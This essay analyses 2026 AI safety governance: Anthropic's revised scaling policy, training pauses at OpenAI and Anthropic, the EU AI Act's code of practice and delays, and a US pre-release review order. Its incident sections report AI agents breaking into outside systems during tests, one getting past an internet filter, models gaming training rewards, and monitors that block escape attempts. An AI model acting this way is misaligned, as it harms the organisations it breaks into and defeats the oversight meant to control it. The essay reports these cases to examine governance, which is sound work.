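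Google DeepMind says that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This condition could apply even if no developer had released a model carelessly. If every developer set the same condition, they could all adopt the protocols or all decline to without breaking their promises, so one would have to move first. Anthropic's 2023 promise was the closest thing the industry had to a first move.

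### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before version 3.0, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise to keep that commitment regardless of what other developers did. In a new appendix, Anthropic listed three situations and promised a delay in only two.

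| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that its risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
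| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" meant that the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The appendix did not promise a delay for models below that level. Above it, one competitor without strong safeguards was enough to release Anthropic from both promises. For example, in roughly the kind of race that people fear, Anthropic and two competitors reach the level together, and only one of the competitors has strong safeguards. Anthropic may then go ahead, because it has no lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards.

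Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on and does not regard as hard commitments. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its more ambitious standards became recommendations for the whole industry.

Under the new policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the benefits of a model justify its risks. If their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. The experts can publish their criticism but cannot stop a release.

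In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix did not cover. Any company is free to consider pausing, so the statement gives a rival little to rely on.

### The reasons and the reply

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic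 cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged the strictest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

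Critics replied that the earlier text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written from the start that it would pause only if others did. Defenders answered that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Even so, people had good reason to take the promise seriously, because Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British support for such policies, had called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

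Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to write better ones or to pause on weaker evidence, but they do not explain why a pause should depend on competitors. The case for that condition therefore rests mostly on the argument about rivals, which is sound if a pause would change nothing at other companies. Anthropic's own account of its influence on them is mixed. The company noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which suggests that its example mattered, but copying a framework is much easier than copying a pause.

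The timing also fits what bargaining theory predicts for self-imposed deadlines. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements, which it found manageable, and rewrote the policy before it had to meet the more burdensome levels. It rejected the alternative of defining those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, because rivals can interpret an open revision more easily than a promise that has been quietly weakened.

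### A rule or the norm?

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the update the policy's most significant yet. Whether it changed a rule or a norm depends on how broadly the norm is stated. If the norm is that safeguards should keep up with capabilities, Anthropic still holds it and has changed only the rules for applying it.

The 2023 policy, however, set a more demanding norm by making each developer responsible for the risk its own models posed, whatever others did. In 2023 Anthropic had ruled out comparing itself with rivals to justify going ahead, but it now allowed that comparison. It also publicly defended the change as the right policy, which by Krasner's reasoning points to a change in Anthropic's norm rather than a lapse.

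The industry may never have shared a norm of pausing unconditionally. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had clauses that made their safeguards depend on others, so the companies probably had no common expectation of an unconditional pause. If so, Anthropic gave up a norm that it held more or less alone and adopted the conditional one its rivals already followed.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses mostly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Developers build "environments" for the model to practise in, such as a simulated computer network. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

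OpenAI first stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly allowed this again in a limited form. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run remained on hold after that pause.

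On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations of its upcoming model Astra, it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release. It made these decisions itself and voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to an official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

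The large run restarted on 28 August under new security requirements. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and announced that OpenAI would soon release the model with limits on its most advanced cybersecurity functions. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. To support the decision to release, it described tests modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

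Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because somebody had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations affected, it learned that two had not noticed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests, in which the model had internet access by design.

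After these incidents, Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), both kinds of evaluation had resumed under stricter conditions, and most of the training had resumed too. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or a better version of the monitor that blocks escape attempts.

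OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, according to AFP, but soon stopped work again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI seems to have held back this model because of test results, much as the 2023 design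 intended, though the recent incidents may also have made it less willing to take risks.

Neither company is likely to have paused because the other had. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal a pause, but each company was responding to the behaviour of its own models. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it was over, and Anthropic waited until most of its training had resumed, so neither pause could reassure a rival while it lasted. However, OpenAI disclosed the hold on its largest run ten days before that run restarted.

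### Promises or incidents?

Incidents explain the summer's training pauses better than the companies' written promises do, and both companies cited incidents. Anthropic did not cite its scaling policy. It had promised a delay in two situations, but both concerned its position relative to competitors, which was not the problem in July. Its 2023 policy might not have required a pause either, because it relied on tests to reveal the danger, and Anthropic later admitted that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

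Written commitments had more effect at OpenAI. It delayed Astra because evaluations suggested that the model might have reached a level defined in the Preparedness Framework, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. But OpenAI decided this within weeks of the break-in, and on 18 August it cited both the break-in and the evaluations as reasons for slowing down. It added that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. It is unclear whether the same evaluations would have delayed Astra without the break-in.

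Before the incidents, Anthropic had also made some changes that no promise required. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. These steps made the models safer, but they are weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed commercial interests for safety, because a model that cheats in training is also a worse product.

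The same doubt applies to the summer pauses, because a developer whose agents break into other companies' computers has to worry about lawsuits, customers and regulators, and may pause out of self-interest. OpenAI did report long delays to its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But pauses of a few weeks gave rivals little time to gain an advantage, so they did not test the case that worried Anthropic in February, a long pause while a competitor keeps going.

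Incidents are hard to predict, which matters for a regime. With a written threshold, competitors at least know in advance when a developer is supposed to stop. If developers stop mainly after something has gone wrong, competitors cannot know whether or when they will pause next, or for how long.

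## The EU code of practice and the moving dates of the AI Act

The AI Act is a European Union law that has been taking effect in stages since August 2024. Unlike a developer's own safety framework, it can be changed only by legislators. In 2025, one of its dates put pressure on the people writing a voluntary code for developers, and in 2026 the legislators postponed another.

### Duties without instructions

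The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products that companies build with them. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, define such a model as one that took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them for regulators and businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train them.

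Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate these models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are broad, so developers need more detail on which tests and safeguards would satisfy them. Technical standards normally provide that detail, but nobody expected them before August 2027, two years after the duties began. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, the code of practice was meant to provide it until then.

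The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. How much certainty they get is less clear. datenrecht.ch described following the code as creating a presumption that a company complies with the law. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, states that such codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. Companies may still rely on this code because the Commission has judged it adequate. Signing therefore gives a developer an accepted way to argue that it complies, but does not make it immune from enforcement.

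### The drafts and the two dates

The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part. The first draft appeared in November 2024, when the Commission expected to present the final text in May 2025. The second followed on 19 December. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that they had little time after receiving comments. They had concentrated on clarifications and details, and warned that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not yet worked on them.

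According to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the third draft was due in the week of 17 February but came out on 11 March, and the final version was due on 2 May. The chairs missed that date too, and the Commission published the code on 10 July, 69 days late but 23 days before the legal duties began.

Missing the May date for the code brought embarrassment and left developers less time to prepare. If the August date had also passed without a code, developers would have had legal duties and no agreed way to meet them. This fits the theory that a deadline has more force when it changes the default outcome, though the volume of comments may explain the timing just as well.

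Developers could not veto the text, but they could refuse to sign it, and a code that the leading developers rejected would not have worked as a stopgap. The Commission's position was also weaker than the August 2025 date suggests, because it could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). For models already on the market, enforcement would start only in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). A developer that refused to sign in 2025 therefore had at least a year before it could face a penalty.

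### What changed between the drafts

The first draft asked signatories for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of the most advanced models, as quoted by The Decoder. The third draft kept outside assessment, which some industry bodies called "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that the Act lets developers choose between internal and external tests, and that few qualified evaluators exist. It asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional, and to encourage it only if a model posed new risks, its developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified evaluator was available.

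The chairs kept the duty, but according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final version exempts a model that is similarly safe to an existing one and a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. These exemptions resemble two of the paper's three conditions. The chairs did not adopt the third, an exemption for developers with enough expertise of their own. It would have mattered most, because every leading developer could have claimed to have that expertise.

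Industry got more of what it wanted on reporting before release. The third draft required developers to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an early account of each model four weeks after first notifying the office of it. The account had to include forecasts of the model's capabilities and plans for reducing its risks. The *Key Considerations* paper objected that training would often be unfinished by then, making the account incomplete and misleading, and asked the chairs to drop the requirement.

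The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) instead relies on a report due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by then and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office therefore has no guaranteed time to review the report before release. Industry seems to have got most of what it wanted on this point. The objection about unfinished training was reasonable, but it justified a later deadline, not one as late as the day of release.

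The first draft's list of risks included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The third draft left discrimination and privacy out of the risks that every signatory had to assess. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights group CDT, criticised this change. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

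Under the final chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Threats to fundamental rights are in a broader set that developers consider when looking for further risks. The members of parliament therefore recovered only part of what they had lost. Industry did not get everything either, since it had asked the chairs in its lobbying paper to remove manipulation from the main list.

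Some of the concessions came well before the deadline. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the March draft had shortened the list of risks and dropped numerical performance indicators, leaving developers more freedom in how they met the code's aims. Because the chairs published each draft, they could learn from the reaction whether developers were likely to sign, and had less reason to save concessions for the end.

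Twelve trade associations still called the March text too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. In July, the German association Bitkom (2025) found the final code simpler and closer to the law than the first drafts, but wanted its vague testing duties improved. The software association BSA (2025) welcomed the greater flexibility and protection of trade secrets, but raised the issue of the timetable again.

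### Who signed

The European Commission set no deadline for signing the code, but in its *General FAQ* it asked existing developers to sign before 1 August 2025, so that it would know who intended to follow the code when the duties began. Its list of full signatories has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe.

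xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to the copyright provisions as an overreach and thought other parts of the code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. That complaint has some basis in the case of outside evaluation, if the lobbying paper is right that the Act allows internal testing. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either.

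Fewer companies accepted new safety duties than signed the code. The safety chapter applies only to the few that make models with systemic risk, so a small firm that never builds one can sign without taking on much. Mistral signed even though it had missed the Paris deadline for a safety framework. The law's fines may have persuaded it when the summit had not, but the code's promise of easier compliance is also enough to explain its decision.

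Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties and must show by other means that they meet them. Refusing to sign does not itself lead to a fine, but breaching those duties can. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the limit is €3 billion. A company that refuses to sign gives up the Commission's accepted method of compliance but avoids any commitments in the code that exceed the law. Meta's choice makes sense if it thought those commitments were more burdensome than the extra paperwork.

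In Krasner's terms, the code has fuller procedures than the Seoul commitments. Signatories report to the AI Office, which also chairs a taskforce of signatories on applying the code consistently. But a developer can sign purely to reduce its legal risk, so its signature doesn't show that it gave up any short-term interest.

### A deadline that produced a later deadline

Another part of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, such as those employers use to select staff or border guards use to check travellers. Others are safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The rules for high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, but standards, guidance and many of the national authorities that would enforce them were late.

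Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025. It would postpone the rules until standards and systems for checking compliance were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text.

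If the talks had failed, the original rules would have applied in August without the key standards, as the law firm Linklaters noted. This should have helped legislators who wanted to keep the original date, since they only had to let the talks fail. But even they had reason to dislike that outcome, because companies would have had to follow rules that nobody was ready to explain or enforce.

Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May 2026, 87 days before the high-risk rules were due to start. The Brussels Times reported it as a surprise in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Both institutions still had to approve the text, and Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.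 That left six days before the deadline. EU regulations usually take effect on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August and too late, so the legislators shortened the wait to three days.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
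| Rules for high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The deadline led the parties to reach an agreement in time, but the agreement mainly postponed the deadline. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

Legislators argued for delay on the grounds that missing standards, guidance and authorities would raise compliance costs by more than keeping the original date could justify. A company that guesses what a future standard will require may have to redo the work when the standard appears, and it cannot put questions to a regulator that has not yet been set up.

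The Decoder's headline on the deal, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*, expresses the opposing view but overstates the delay. The more serious objection is that postponement rewards those who were not ready. Companies that waited for an extension saved the money that others spent early to prepare for August 2026. National governments were slow to set up their authorities and then approved the delay in the Council. Companies now have a precedent for expecting another postponement if standards are late again in 2027.

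The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system sold before the rules apply is exempt afterwards. Its maker can keep selling new units of the same model as long as the design does not change significantly. Products sold during the extra sixteen months may therefore never have to meet the requirements. Although the missing standards are a good reason to give companies more time, they are a poor reason to exempt what is sold in the meantime.

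The legislators improved on the Commission's proposal in one respect by fixing the dates. Under that proposal, the rules might have started earlier if the standards were ready, but nobody could have known when. Fixed dates let companies and regulators prepare at the same time, provided they believe the dates will not move again.

### Using the new powers

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines. Two days earlier, it had introduced an enforcement team of 38 people (McNeil, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,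 2026). Lawfare cites a report in which Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler represents developers of general-purpose models and 29 August was a Saturday.

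One set of requests, on safety, covered how developers protected their models, arranged outside evaluations and monitored models after release. The office did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office about compliance. Companies that had joined the talks did not receive this second set, so developers have a reason to cooperate voluntarily.

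A request for information is an early step. A developer can be fined for a misleading answer, and if the information is insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

The Commission also threatened stronger measures in public. When a journalist asked on 11 September about the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That threat is less useful against failures during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because the Commission cannot recall a model that its developer has not released.

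According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until the test environments are ready, it will have to rely largely on what developers and their chosen evaluators report.

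## The US pre-release review: from 90 days to 30

The United States has no law like the AI Act, so in 2026 its government asked developers for voluntary early access to frontier models. Much of the dispute was about how many days the government could have a model before anyone else. President Trump backed away from 90 days in May and accepted 30 in June.

### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that seemed able to find security flaws in software around the world. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies. It was also in a legal fight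 with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been letting the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, test their models before release since 2024. On 5 May the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). By then White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for a broader system. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them. The administration reportedly also considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for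 advanced AI* (2026).

### The cancelled signing

The draft executive order of May, which Gizmodo published in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access for "up to 90 days". A developer could therefore offer less time or no access at all. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) was wrong to describe the review as mandatory, as was WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which said the draft would have required companies to give access 90 days in advance.

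The White House shared the draft with companies late on Tuesday 19 May, and Trump was due to sign it that Thursday. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

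David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, had called him shortly before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) reported that some critics feared a 90-day window would delay products or prevent companies from sharing models with allied governments for testing, and that others questioned why the Treasury should help evaluate AI models. Gizmodo also relayed a more practical explanation, that the leading chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

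The short notice favoured whoever spoke to the president last, because supporters of the order had no time to answer Sacks before the ceremony. But the White House had set its own date and lost little by missing it, so the supporters could try again.

### Twelve days later

Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, worked with Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models would only become more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks taking part by phone. Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough support in the industry and approved it that night, according to WIRED. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

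The Federal Register published the signed text, Executive Order 14409, as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's section on frontier models is almost identical to the draft's.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Longest government access before release to trusted partners | 90 days | 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
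| Who decides which models the review covers | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Time for agencies to design the system | 60 days | 60 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the head of its standards institute | Agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of that institute |

### How the review works

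The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA are responsible for developing the benchmark and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that level.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that this gave the director too much discretion, which the government could use against companies it was already fighting, such as Anthropic.

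If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access under rules that protect the developer's secrets. They can also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or hospitals. These partners get the model before the public so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days end when the model is released to these partners. WIRED and O'Brien both described them as the period before public release, which understates how long the public might wait. If the government uses all 30 days and the partners then have the model for three weeks, the public gets it after 51 days. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. Developers may mind this part of the wait less, because partners can be paying customers.

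The order does not specify what happens if the government finds a serious danger. It gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or stop a release, and it doesn't require the developer to fix anything. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing or permit system for new models. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section and doesn't affect their powers under other laws.

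### What the concession was worth

The government gave up two-thirds of the window, but the window was a voluntary maximum, so a developer could have offered ten days under either version. The number mattered mainly because officials would probably have asked for the whole period, and a developer that offered less would have had to explain why.

Cutting the review to 30 days may also have limited the government less than it seems. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be reviewing about six models at once with 90-day reviews, and about two with 30-day reviews. The same staff could therefore spend roughly as many working hours on each model either way. The main loss is time for steps that more staff can't speed up, such as waiting for software companies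 to repair the flaws that a model has found.

What each side could do without an order helps explain why the government made the concession. Developers could have continued the existing tests and released models when they liked. The government would have kept those tests too, but it could not have imposed a general review on its own. Just Security argued that a mandatory system needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. The equal-gains split would favour the developers because they had the better fallback.

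But both fallbacks were getting worse. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had described the alternative to an order as "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials seeking access case by case through private channels. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that if a new model enabled a major cyberattack, a White House without a plan would overreact. Developers had reason to fear such a reaction, which may be why some urged the administration to act. Stronger models were coming, though nobody knew exactly when, and this put pressure on both sides.

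How much the developers gave up is uncertain. Tech Jacks Solutions wrote that the developers had reportedly asked for 14 days. If so, the government moved 60 days, from 90 to 30, and the developers moved 16. But the article is weak evidence for the 14-day figure, because it wrongly called the draft mandatory.

Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 addressed the complaint about delay but not Sacks's fear that a voluntary review would turn into licensing. The draft had already disclaimed licensing, and the signed order kept the rest of the structure, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). A commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the change "a very small one" compared with what Trump's remarks in May had suggested. That seems right about the system's design, but a difference of two months would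 matter a good deal to a developer about to release a model.

### The August deadline

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework. Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was truly voluntary. On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been ready on time. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

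The next day officials briefed a group of companies that included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. People familiar with the briefing told Axios that the framework covered closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The agencies had therefore met their deadline but left one of the hardest questions open. Bargaining theory predicts this outcome when missing a deadline would mainly cause embarrassment. Because the text was secret, the agencies could also call the framework complete without outsiders being able to check.

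The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd because a developer cannot take back published weights, which would make a pre-release review more useful for open models than for equally capable closed ones.

The benchmark should arguably stay secret, since developers could otherwise train a model to stay just below the threshold. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework itself is not classified. Smaller developers need to know its terms to decide whether to take part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that companies left out of the briefing would stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

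Even the largest developers may have had little part in designing the framework, although the order directed agencies to design it with them. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported just before the briefing that the companies had yet to see the details. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen only an early version.

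In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy strengthened the biggest developers while everyone else worked without knowing what the framework contained. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including whether participating developers could still share models with foreign governments.

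### Who has taken part

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 30 days after the August briefing. If the review started after the briefing, it probably fitted within the window, but OpenAI may have given the government access earlier.

Altman's statement is the clearest public evidence that anyone has used the framework. Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose a review or its results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other developers may have taken part without announcing it.

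This secrecy limits the framework's value as a regime. The framework has a norm that developers should let the government examine the most dangerous models first, and a procedure for deciding which models those are. But a confidential review can reassure rivals only if the developer chooses to talk about it, as OpenAI did.

### The restriction on Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without using the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling its two newest models, Fable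 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported.

The letter apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had not used formal tests or agreed thresholds, and it could not rule out that officials were punishing a company they disliked. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questioned the legal basis, calling export-control law "a strained fit". It noted that in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

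The department ended the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026)). A court challenge could easily take longer, so the government's fallback was stronger in practice than its lack of statutory power suggested.

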